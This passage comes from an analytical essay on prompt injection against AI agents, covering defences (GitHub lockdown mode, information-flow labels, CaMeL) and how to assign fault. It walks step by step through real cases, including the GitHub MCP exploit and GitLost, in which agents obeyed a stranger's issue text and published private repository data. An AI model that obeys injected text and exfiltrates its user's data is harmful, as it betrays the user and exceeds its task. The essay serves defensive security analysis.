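The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, lower than the formula predicts, probably because the attempts were not independent. Some tasks are easier to hijack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably working on a hard one. Even so, an attacker with less than a one in 20 chance on the first attempt succeeded more often than not within 100 attempts.

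Attackers can also make many attempts with little effort. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At Fable 5.1's rate of five successes in 7,124 runs, the formula gives about a 50% chance of hijacking at least one agent in 1,000 attempts. The real figure could be well above or below that, because a thousand copies of one email are not independent attempts. If the email works on one copy of the model, it will probably work on many others.

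### Scams, persuasion and what to repair

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, which means deceiving someone into doing what an attacker wants. In its post on Atlas, the company says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

OpenAI concludes from this comparison that it should keep training the model and limit the damage when training fails. Its March 2026 article gives the example of a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its systems cap refunds and flag suspicious emails. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. Safe Url then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. OpenAI puts less trust in filters that screen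 incoming text, because recognising a well-written injection is as hard as recognising a lie.

The Decoder objects that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users. People fall for scams through inattention, trust or time pressure, and training can help them, but prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model. The Decoder therefore says OpenAI has to find a technical fix. Until then, it considers agents hard to justify for sensitive tasks such as banking.

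The Decoder's objection has some force against the Atlas post, which tells users to limit the agent's access to their accounts, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad prompts. It has less force against the March article, where most of the safeguards are OpenAI's own work. The Decoder also assumes that a technical fix exists, which David C doubts. To support its case, it says that targeted attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 more than three times in ten. That figure matches the success rate when attackers had ten attempts, whereas the rate for a single attempt was 4.7%.

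The comparison with people may also make the models look better than they are. Schneier, in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, argues that current models are far more gullible than people. A drive-through worker who gets a strange demand for money can say they need to ask the boss, whereas a model tends to decide for itself. Schneier blames training that rewards confident and pleasing answers and prepares models for average cases rather than extreme ones. On this account, gullibility results partly from choices that laboratories could change. The Atlas agent does roughly what Schneier's worker does when it asks its user about a suspicious email, as it now does.

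Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, goes further than OpenAI and wants to replace the term "prompt injection" because it sounds too technical. *Enterprise AI agents remain dangerously vulnerable to simple text-based attacks* (2026) reports that he told The Register "AI is just gullible" and called the attack "actually just persuasion". His team showed this by sending the code editor Cursor on a "treasure hunt".

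This description explains why blocking particular wordings is not a lasting fix. After Zenity got a customer service agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to hand over customer records, Microsoft blocked the prompts Zenity had used. Bargury responded in SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* that an attacker can phrase the same request differently. The recommended approach, in SC Media's words, is to "assume prompt injection" and design the system expecting that someone will hijack the model. Zenity sells security for agents, so the advice suits its business, but David C, who has no product to sell, reaches much the same conclusion.

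David C also recommends repairs outside the model for his "confusable deputy". Training the model and marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but the main protection should come from ordinary software that enforces fixed limits on what the system can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model. The article recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under that rule, Dana's assistant would have lost access to the program runner as soon as it read the stranger's invitation.

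## The case for blaming the arrangement of authority

Lowering a model's privileges limits what it can do but leaves it as easy to mislead as before. People who favour this kind of repair see the flaw as a path through the system. Text enters through one part, the model turns it into a request, the user's credentials authorise the request, and another part does the harm. Users want each of these steps for other tasks. Nobody can find the path by inspecting a single part, and a maker who tries to close it by changing only one part usually has to remove something users need. Hardy reasoned this way about the compiler, as did Leveson about accidents in which nothing broke.

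### The GitHub MCP case

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with an account can open an issue on a public repository, usually to report a bug or ask for a feature. GitHub also publishes an official MCP tool server, through which an agent can read issues and files and propose changes to a project, known as pull requests. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the Zurich security firm show how a stranger could use these functions to obtain a developer's private data:

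1. The user connects Claude Desktop to GitHub with a token that covers a public repository, which holds a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones.
2. The attacker opens an issue on the public repository. Its text asks for information about the project's author, including the author's other projects, to be added to the public project.
3. The user asks the agent, which runs on the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.
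4. The agent fetches the issues through the server and reads the attacker's text.
5. The agent uses the same token to read the private repositories.
6. The agent opens a pull request on the public repository that contains what it found, where anyone can read it.

The pull request gave away the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

GitHub's rules allowed the stranger to open the issue, the token gave the agent access to everything it read, and the server carried out valid requests. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but many choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* comments that "everything here is working as designed". The model may be an exception. Asking it to look at issues gives no authority to the people who wrote them, so by the standard of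 Anthropic's current constitution it should have treated the text as information. Invariant Labs responds that training cannot anticipate what every deployment needs to protect. The same sequence of calls, for example, would do little harm to a developer whose repositories were all public.

Invariant Labs concludes that "this is not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself" and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by patching the server. The firm sells the monitoring tools it recommends instead, which is a reason to check the second claim against what GitHub did next.

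### What GitHub changed in the server

GitHub first made its hosted server scan tool calls that involve public repositories and block any that contain a secret, such as an access key. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, and a salary or the name of a repository would pass the scan.

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) introduced an optional lockdown mode, in which the server returns text from a public repository only if the text's author has push access, the right to change the code directly. The same release began removing hidden characters and invisible text from issues by default, but Invariant's issue was written in ordinary visible English.

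Lockdown mode would have stopped Invariant's attack at step 4, because the attacker had no push access, so the model would never have seen the issue. GitHub made this change on its own, in the server, so Invariant's claim was too strong as worded.

However, the change also removes much of what the user asked for, since many issues on a public project come from outsiders. DevClass had called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude" for this reason. In its guidance for automated workflows, GitHub says people can turn lockdown off for tasks such as sorting issues, planning work from them and detecting spam. The filter can also block too much. A tester in Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) could not load issues from a repository owned by others, even one by an author who should have had push access. The tester's token apparently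 lacked permission to check who had that access.

Lockdown mode has also had a confused deputy problem. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), when several users shared a server over the web, lockdown mode ran every user's permission checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first.

GitHub could have gone further by enforcing the rule Invariant suggests for a separate monitoring product, that an agent may use only one repository per session. Every call in Invariant's attack passed through GitHub's server, which received the name of each repository. The server would have to link the calls of one session, which is harder now that MCP has removed sessions from the protocol. The rule would also not stop attacks in which the instructions came from a web page or the data left by email. GitHub can block attacks that run entirely through its own server, with some inconvenience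 to users, but Invariant is right about attacks that start or end in another company's tool.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes the case as an example of the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to send information out. Willison had worried that users would combine MCP servers that each supplied one of these, but GitHub's server supplied all three.

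A leak of this kind needs all three elements, so removing any one of them breaks the path:

| Element removed | Method in the GitHub case | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A token that covers only the public repository | Help that draws on private code |
| Malicious instructions | Lockdown mode | Reports from outsiders |
| A way out | The server's read-only mode | Comments and pull requests by the agent |

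With the narrower token, the agent might still obey the stranger and open a pull request, but it could publish only what was already public. In read-only mode, it might read the private repositories but could not post their contents on GitHub. This last repair is the easiest to get wrong, because a system can have ways to send data out that nobody recognizes. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recommends treating links to unapproved websites as public channels, since displaying such a link can send data to the site.

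The trifecta describes only leaks. The stranger's text and a tool that runs programs were enough for the stranger to take over Dana's laptop, and removing the private data would not have prevented it.

### Giving each request its own authority

Hardy's capabilities would be a less blunt remedy than permanently removing an element, because each request would carry its own permission and authority could vary with the task. In the GitHub case, the harness would turn the user's request into a narrow grant, such as permission to read issues in the public repository, and attach it to each call. The stranger's text could still lead the model to request a private file, but the model would have no capability for that file, so the server would reject the request.

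GitHub has taken a small step in this direction. In January 2026, the server began hiding tools that an older "classic" token does not cover, according to GitHub (2026). The hosted server also asks users who sign in through OAuth for additional permissions when a tool needs them. These checks limit the kinds of operation allowed, but Invariant's attack used permitted operations on the wrong repositories.

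The hard part is deciding what authority to grant. A request to list the issues in one repository is easy to translate into permissions. If the user instead asks the agent to fix whatever the issues report, the agent may need access to a private library that nobody anticipated. The harness must then either refuse or ask for more authority after the model has read text written by a stranger.

### Tracking where data came from

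Information-flow control lets an agent keep broad permissions but restricts what it can do with data from a given source. In the version Microsoft describes, the system labels each piece of data for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and confidentiality (public, private or a list of permitted readers). When the agent combines data, the result takes the most restrictive labels of its sources. Before each tool call, a policy engine, which is ordinary software outside the model, checks the labels and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

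Microsoft and GitHub label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Microsoft's policy for the GitHub case is that an agent whose context is both untrusted and private may not post to a public channel. It works like this:

| Event | Integrity of the context | Confidentiality of the context | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks about issues in the public repository | Trusted | Public | None needed |
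| The agent reads the issues | Untrusted | Public | Allow |
| The agent reads a private repository | Untrusted | Private | Allow |
| The agent tries to open a public pull request | Untrusted | Private | Block or ask the user |

The policy engine would make the same decision however persuasive the stranger was, without having to detect the attack or evaluate the wording of the issue. No amount of training can guarantee that consistency in a model.

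Lists of readers allow finer rules. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not authorised to see the figures yet, has asked about them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the figures to Marco without asking. This case has no attacker, so the same mechanism also catches an honest mistake by the model.

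Invariant's rule and SAMOS both stop the GitHub attack earlier, at step 5, when the agent turns to another repository. SAMOS is a gateway between the harness and the tool servers that Ntousakis (2026) designed for a Brown University master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*. It labels each tool as high or low in confidentiality and blocks private reads once the session has taken in public material. Microsoft's policy is less intrusive than either, because the agent can still use private code to investigate a stranger's bug report and tell the user what it found. Invariant's rule would even stop an agent from working on two public repositories, which hold nothing secret to leak.

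All of these depend on accurate labels, which people have to write by hand. The tool that reads files from GitHub works on both public and private repositories, so one label for the tool is not enough. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the status of each repository or splitting the tool in two. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study of the GitHub attack, which does not measure how many ordinary tasks SAMOS would interrupt.

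Microsoft's labels have a different weakness, because they treat everything in a private repository as trusted. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint containing hidden instructions into a private issue, the context becomes private but remains trusted. Microsoft's policy for the GitHub case would then let the agent post in public. Stricter labels would close this gap but also interrupt more legitimate work, as the AGATE gate did.

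### Planning before reading untrusted text

Labels limit the damage after a model has read a stranger's instructions. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich, keeps those instructions away from the model that chooses the actions (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025).

A "privileged" model sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A separate interpreter runs the program. When a step requires understanding outside text, such as finding a date in an email, a "quarantined" model with no tools reads the text and returns the answer in a fixed format. The privileged model never sees that answer. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and who may read it, and checks this record against a policy before every tool call. CaMeL calls these records capabilities,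 though they are attached to data, whereas Hardy's were held by programs.

In the GitHub case, the program would fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the summary to the user. It would contain no step that reads a private repository. The stranger's text could not add one, but it could still make the summary misleading, because CaMeL protects the choice of actions and does not ensure that the quarantined model's reports are true.

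This protection reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, the set of test tasks that Zhang and colleagues also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. That loss is modest if the tasks are typical, but it is much larger for some kinds of request. Dana's assistant could not plan its work before reading the calendar, because the entries contained the tasks. An agent that has to resolve whatever issues people have reported also can't plan its work before reading them.

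Microsoft's toolkit for building agents offers a compromise. The planning model can query a quarantined model about outside text or request the text itself. If it reads the text, the system marks its context as untrusted and restricts what it can do afterwards. With this design, Dana's assistant could have read the invitation and proposed running the preparation program, but the policy would have blocked the call or sent it to Dana for approval.

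### Searching for dangerous paths in advance

An organisation can also look for these paths before anyone uses the agent. Invariant found the GitHub attack with an automated analyser for what it calls toxic agent flows, in which outside text sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls. A basic search labels every tool by whether it can read private data, bring in text from outsiders or send information out, and reports any set of tools that covers all three. Like the two questions that deployers can ask about each tool, this method avoids checking every combination of tools.

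MCP already lets a server mark a tool as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world, and Microsoft proposes deriving default policies from these marks. For instance, a read-only tool that reaches the outside world would accept only public data as input. The policies depend on the accuracy of the marks, which the tool's own maker provides.

Such a search flags nearly every useful assistant, including any that has GitHub's full server installed. It is more useful for choosing where to put a rule or which tools to leave out. GitHub's server lets users enable individual tools, which GitHub promoted mainly as a way to save space in the model's input. A user who enabled only the tools for reading files and pull requests would also have removed the server's means of sending data out.

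### The same path in GitHub's own product

In July 2026, the security firm Noma found the same path in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product where GitHub controlled most of the parts. It runs agents on repository tasks automatically, using either Claude or GitHub's own Copilot, with no person approving each action. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes Noma's test. The test workflow read newly assigned issues, replied with public comments and could read the organisation's other repositories. An issue posing as a request from a sales executive led the agent to post the contents of a private file as a public comment.

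GitHub had several defences by then. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), since March the workflows had by default shown agents in public repositories only material from approved authors. Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports whether Noma's workflow had this filter on. The filter also did not limit which repositories an agent could read. By default, it applied to every repository that the token could reach, though the deployer could narrow this setting. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, acknowledged in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system recorded movements of private data without blocking them.

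By default, GitHub's gateway for these workflows now lets an agent that runs in a public repository read only public repositories, and stops any agent that has read private data from writing to a public one (*MCP Gateway Configuration*). Either rule would have blocked the path in Noma's test. A deployer who wants private data to reach a public repository can turn the rules off with a setting that GitHub added in *feat* (2026). GitHub made that code change on 12 July, five days after Noma's disclosure, but has not linked the two.

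This history counts against the claim that no component's maker can remove the path alone. GitHub could remove it because it ran the gateway between the agent and its tools, where it could see both what the agent had read and where it was trying to write. The claim is true of a maker that controls one part of a system, but it weakens as a single company controls more parts.

### Who receives the report

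A researcher who blames the arrangement of authority still has to report the problem to somebody. If every maker can truthfully reply that the flaw is not in its component, the diagnosis may leave nobody with the job of repairing it. Noma did have GitHub to report to, and proposed a note in the documentation to warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web, GitHub had not added the note when Noma published its findings.

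Information-flow labels have the same problem, because they require work from two parties. GitHub's server can now attach labels to its results if a user turns the feature on, but the harness has to enforce them. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the documentation for the labeling code, explains that the enforcement engine "lives in a separate service". GitHub's command-line version of Copilot enforces the labels only as an experiment and only for some of the server's tools. Server makers and harness authors each have a reason to wait, because neither gains much from supporting labels until the other does too.

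Supporters of this view can reply that the arrangement's owner is whoever assembles the permissions. In Invariant's case that was the user, who gave the agent one token for both public and private repositories. In Noma's test it was the organisation running the workflow, since GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that workflows cannot read other repositories unless someone supplies a token that covers them. Either could have narrowed the token's access without help from any component's maker.

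At that point the view amounts to blaming whoever connects the parts. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) does this in its title, which presents a flaw in how authority was arranged as the deployer's misconfiguration. This is fair when one party chose the permissions, could have managed with fewer and could see the danger. An organisation that lets an agent read private code and answer strangers in public meets the first condition and probably the second. Whether it could see the danger depends partly on warnings like the one Noma asked GitHub to publish.

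The two views still differ when nobody chose the whole set of permissions, as on Dana's laptop, where each permission made sense when Dana granted it, or when the party that assembles the permissions cannot arrange them safely. A deployer can narrow a token, but cannot enforce labels that a server does not send or make a harness check labels. Microsoft plans to propose standard labels and policies to the MCP community. Until harnesses enforce something like them across tools from different makers, most deployers can only choose which part of the trifecta to give up.

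## Whether a test can single out the faulty component

The four views differ on whether fault is a discoverable fact. If it is, a good enough test applied to the record of a leak would identify the faulty component and settle the makers' dispute. If the fault lies in the arrangement of authority, the test should identify several components or none. Researchers have built tests of this kind for ordinary software, for causation in general and, since 2025, for teams of agents. The GitHub leak, in which a stranger's issue led an agent to publish private data in a pull request, is a good case to try them on.

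### Blame in software contracts

In programming, a contract is a promise about a piece of code that the computer checks while the program runs. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function that accepts whole numbers above 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. If another part of the program passes it a 5, that part is at fault. If it receives a 12 and returns 200, the function is at fault.

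Assigning blame is harder when one part of a program gives another part a function to run later, as plug-ins do. No checker can establish in advance how such a function will behave, so it checks the inputs and outputs when the function runs. Findler and Felleisen blame whichever part supplied the bad value. The part that received the function is at fault if it passes in a number that the function's contract forbids, and the part that provided the function is at fault if the function returns a forbidden result. This rule works even when the failure appears long after the function was handed over. It would suit agents well, since a harness also receives tools from other parties and runs them later.

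The rule does not identify a culprit in the GitHub leak. The server's contract was roughly to fulfill any well-formed request with a valid token. Every call met that condition and every reply was correct, so a checker would have reported no violation. The nearest thing to a broken promise involves Anthropic's current rule that a model should treat text in tool results as information. But a contract in this sense needs a condition that software can test at runtime, and it is hard to see how a program would test whether a model has treated text that way.

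*AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a test that comes close to singling out the faulty component. The test classes a tool call as "observation-driven" if the call depends on untrusted text more than the user's task warrants. In the GitHub case, reading the private repositories would count as observation-driven. In Dana's case, the result depends on how much the request to deal with the calendar entries warranted, which is the point in dispute.

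A contract that is too loose can also put the blame in the wrong place. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that lists prime numbers. One function, "sift", removes the multiples of a number, and another, "sieve", applies "sift" repeatedly. The finished list has a contract requiring it to contain only primes. A bug in "sift" lets the number 4 through, but the checker blames the list because only the list's contract mentions primes. A programmer who finds nothing wrong there can write a stricter contract for "sieve", which moves the blame to "sieve", and then one for "sift", which moves it to the function with the bug. In tests on a collection of programs, this procedure found the faulty component in most cases. It failed in some because the programming language, Racket, could not express the contract needed.

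Blame for the leak would move in the same way. Suppose GitHub required callers to keep private data out of public pull requests. The harness would then be at fault for the next leak, because it made the call. If the harness's author imposed the same requirement on the model's output, the blame would pass to the model. The checker would blame whichever party had not set strict requirements for its neighbours. Lazarek and colleagues could tell when blame had reached the right place because each of their programs had exactly one known bug, but nobody knows whether the leak came from a single bug. Often there is also no contract to tighten, because most frameworks for teams of agents let an agent act on the messages it receives without verifying them, according to He, Xing and colleagues (2026) in *Position*.

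The contract itself can also be at fault. In *Correct Blame for Contracts*, Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues (2011) discuss a contract that guarantees a function will receive only positive numbers, although the contract's own test of the function passes it a 0. An existing checker blamed one of the two parties, neither of which had supplied the 0. They propose that a checker blame a party only if that party controls the flow of values into the check that failed. Their checker treats the contract as a third party and blames it in this case. This is the closest that contract research comes to blaming an arrangement of components rather than a single component. However, the checker catches only contracts that violate their own guarantees, so a contract that leaves something out, as the GitHub server's did, produces no error.

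### Counterfactual causes and degrees of responsibility

In a counterfactual test, the investigator supposes that one thing had been different and works out whether the harm would still have happened. The test can be used even where no promises were made.

The simplest version fails when there is a backup. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use the example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown, so under the simple test her throw is not a cause. A definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl avoids this by letting the investigator change other circumstances too. One event causes another if both happened and the second depends on the first under some such change. If Billy does not throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not,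 because the definition also requires the investigator to keep to the process that actually broke the bottle, and Billy's rock never hit it.

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a score. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on a particular cause. The degree of responsibility of that cause is

1 / (k + 1)

and anything that is not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter scores 1, since any of them could have reversed the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each scores 1/6.

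The GitHub leak needed the stranger's text, a model that obeyed it, a token that covered private repositories, and a channel for publishing the data, which was the server's ability to open public pull requests. Removing any one of these would have prevented the leak without any other change, so k is 0, each scores 1, and the test does not single one out. If the agent had also been able to comment on public issues and had published the data both ways, closing either channel alone would not have stopped the leak. Each channel would then score 1/2, while the other three conditions would still score 1.

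Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses a different formula for failures that need several things at once, because testing them one at a time can make each look fully responsible. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the outcome into shares that add up to the whole. To calculate it, one adds the conditions in every possible order and counts how often each completes a set that produces the leak. Shah applies it to the steps of an agent's run, but it also works for the conditions of the leak:

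| Condition | Responsibility, one channel | Responsibility, two channels | Shapley share, one channel | Shapley share, two channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's text | 1 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Obedient model | 1 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Broad token | 1 | 1 | 25% | 30% |
| Public pull requests | 1 | 1/2 | 25% | 5% |
| Public comments | – | 1/2 | – | 5% |

With one channel, both formulas give every condition the same score. With two, they give the channels lower scores than the other conditions, which is a bad result because a careless maker's score falls when someone else has been careless too. With ten open channels, all used, each channel would score 1/10. If the agent had used only the pull request and left the comments as an unused backup, the pull request would score 1/2 and the comments 0, as with Suzy and Billy, even though preventing the leak would still require closing both.

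The degree of responsibility is more useful for planning repairs. A score of 1 means that whoever controls the condition can prevent the leak alone, and a score of 1/2 means that one other change is also needed.

The result also depends on what the investigator lists. The user's request to look at the issues would score 1, and so would GitHub's decision to let strangers open issues. Few people would call either a fault, because neither the user nor GitHub had a duty to act otherwise. The formula does not account for such duties. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions ignore intentions and alternative actions, which they think should be part of a moral judgement.

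*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal, since people are more inclined to call an unusual event a cause. In the leak, this would probably single out the stranger's text. That is fair to everyone else, but the text is not a component that any maker can repair. Among the remaining conditions, the result would depend on whether it is normal to give an agent a token that covers everything. Many developers do, and the parties disagree about whether they should.

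Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what a party knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For the user who granted the broad token, the degree of blame is the probability, as the user saw it, that all the other conditions would be in place. A user who had never heard of prompt injection might have put it near zero, while one who had read about such attacks might have put it at 0.1. Chockler and Halpern note that legal arguments may depend instead on what a party should have known. Somebody then has to decide what a user of GitHub's server ought to have read, which is again a question of duty.

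Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, include such a standard in their formula. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to how much its decisions raised the probability of the harm, and is zero if a reasonably informed party in that role could not have foreseen it. In the leak, neutralising any one party's contribution brings the probability to about zero, so everyone who could have foreseen the leak gets the same share, and only the judgement about foresight separates the parties. Hu and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to the lack of a document setting out each party's obligations before deployment.

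### Automated failure attribution

Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate the narrower task of identifying, from the log of a failed multi-agent run, which agent caused the failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced this task and a dataset for it, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They call an action a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest counts.

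The dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems. The short logs have at most 10 steps and come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm. The long logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose system designed by people. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures.

With GPT-4o as judge, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. The first result came from showing GPT-4o the whole log at once. The second came from showing it one step at a time, a method that identified the right agent only about 32% of the time.

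Results have improved a good deal since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that reconstructs how information passed from step to step and selects up to four suspects. A model then judges whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks more recent models the question directly.

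| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
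| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The last three rows seem to cover only half the dataset, since their percentages match whole numbers out of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The best result for steps in long logs, 39.3%, would then be 11 out of 28. The figures may well keep rising. A simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 7B, found the right step in 48% of short logs. The model's own answers were right 14% of the time at best, so its activations contained more relevant information than its answers showed.

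A perfect score would still not settle whose fault a failure was, because accuracy here means agreement with the labels, and the labels depend on a rule for choosing among several causes. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Correcting either step would have saved the run. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible because its error came earlier. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that holds the checker responsible, because the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. The two benchmarks would mark different answers correct for the same log because their rules reflect different views of duty.

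EMFA breaks ties with "responsibility-boundary principles", which separate, for instance, the author of a plan from the agent that carried it out. *DeFA* (2026) checks whether a correct alternative was feasible at the time, then compares how directly each error explains the failure.

People disagree about the labels too. Who&When's experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step they thought had contributed to a failure, in 289 logs. Of the steps anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts that it began by writing code. Language models disagree as well. In *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failed runs.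 All three agreed on 766 runs and a majority agreed on another 346, but people had to review the remaining 384.

A failure can have several valid attributions, according to In and colleagues. Their figures could also mean that some experts missed errors, and the team deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what to count. Chen and colleagues' experts labelled according to a stated rule, and their agreement was moderate to substantial. Before discussing their labels, they scored 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies measured agreement differently, but the contrast fits the idea that people can agree on fault once they share a standard.

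These benchmarks also differ from the GitHub leak in that they consist of failed attempts at research questions and coding tasks, with no attacker. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a much larger successor, Who&When Pro, with 12,000 failed runs, but the answer must still be an agent and a step in the run. A token that the user granted a month earlier is not a step, so a program that answers in this form could not name it.

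### What the logs must contain

Who&When's logs contain what the agents produced but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, records 220 failures in much more detail. Each step includes the agent's identity, its complete input, its output, and the name, arguments, results and status of any tool it used. Each run also comes with the agents' prompts and tools and the system's design. With this information, their standard method found the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs, prompts and design, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps.

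Re-running part of a failed run requires even more care. Shah's tool repeatedly returns to a chosen step, has the model decide again, and lets the run continue, to measure how often the failure recurs. It needs the exact state from which the model decided, including the full message history and the tool descriptions. Even then, a model on a shared service may respond differently to the same input, so the tool reports probabilities. An early step can appear to be at fault only because re-running it also re-runs the later step that mattered. Shah therefore picks the last step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference. The method found the right answer in small artificial cases that Shah had built to have one. It used simulated tools because repeating a real payment or deletion a hundred times would be unsafe.

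To test the conditions of a leak, an investigator would also need to know what the token covered, what the user had approved and where each piece of text came from. A tool server's log contains little of this, because MCP calls don't have to include it. GitHub's log could show which calls were made with the user's token, but not whose text led to them. If a tool receives only the agent's identity, an investigator can find out whose account was used, but can't compare the run with one in which the stranger had written nothing.

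The harness has the missing information if its author chose to keep it, so one of the parties in the dispute holds the best evidence.

Poor records lead to wrong repairs as well as unfair blame. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model, and warns that operators may retrain a model when they should isolate its memory. Attackers can exploit this by designing attacks that spread responsibility as widely as possible, as *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out.

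### A contract for the combination

A complete log would show what happened, but not which change someone was obliged to make. A written contract covering the combination of components could settle that in advance. Findler (2002), in *Behavioral Software Contracts*, argues that a market for software components needs producers and users to agree on each party's obligations, how to monitor them and how to assign blame. Makers of agent components have agreed on the form of a tool call, but rarely on who must act when two tools are dangerous together.

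For the GitHub case, such a contract could build on Microsoft's labels:

1. The server's maker labels every result with its source and its permitted readers.
2. The harness's author keeps the labels attached and blocks any public post that draws on private data, unless the user approves that particular post.
3. The harness's author records each decision, the labels behind it and what the user saw.

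If private data then leaked because a result had no label, the server's maker would be in default. If the labels were right but the post went out without approval, the harness's author would be in default. A user who approved a prompt that named the private data could blame neither. Each duty falls on a party that controls what reaches the relevant check, as Dimoulas and colleagues' criterion requires. The model's maker promises nothing here, so it would not be in default if the model obeyed the stranger. Anyone who objects would have to propose a promise that the maker could keep.

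Private data could still leak even if the parties performed every duty. For example, an employee might copy a private figure by hand into a public issue, which the server would correctly label as public, and an agent could then repeat the figure anywhere. More seriously, the contract covers only posts that draw on private data, so it would not protect Dana, whose attacker wanted to run a program. In that case the fault would lie in the contract, and whoever wrote it would have to add a rule about which text may lead to a command.

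## How bug reports, CVE records and bounties assign a flaw to an owner

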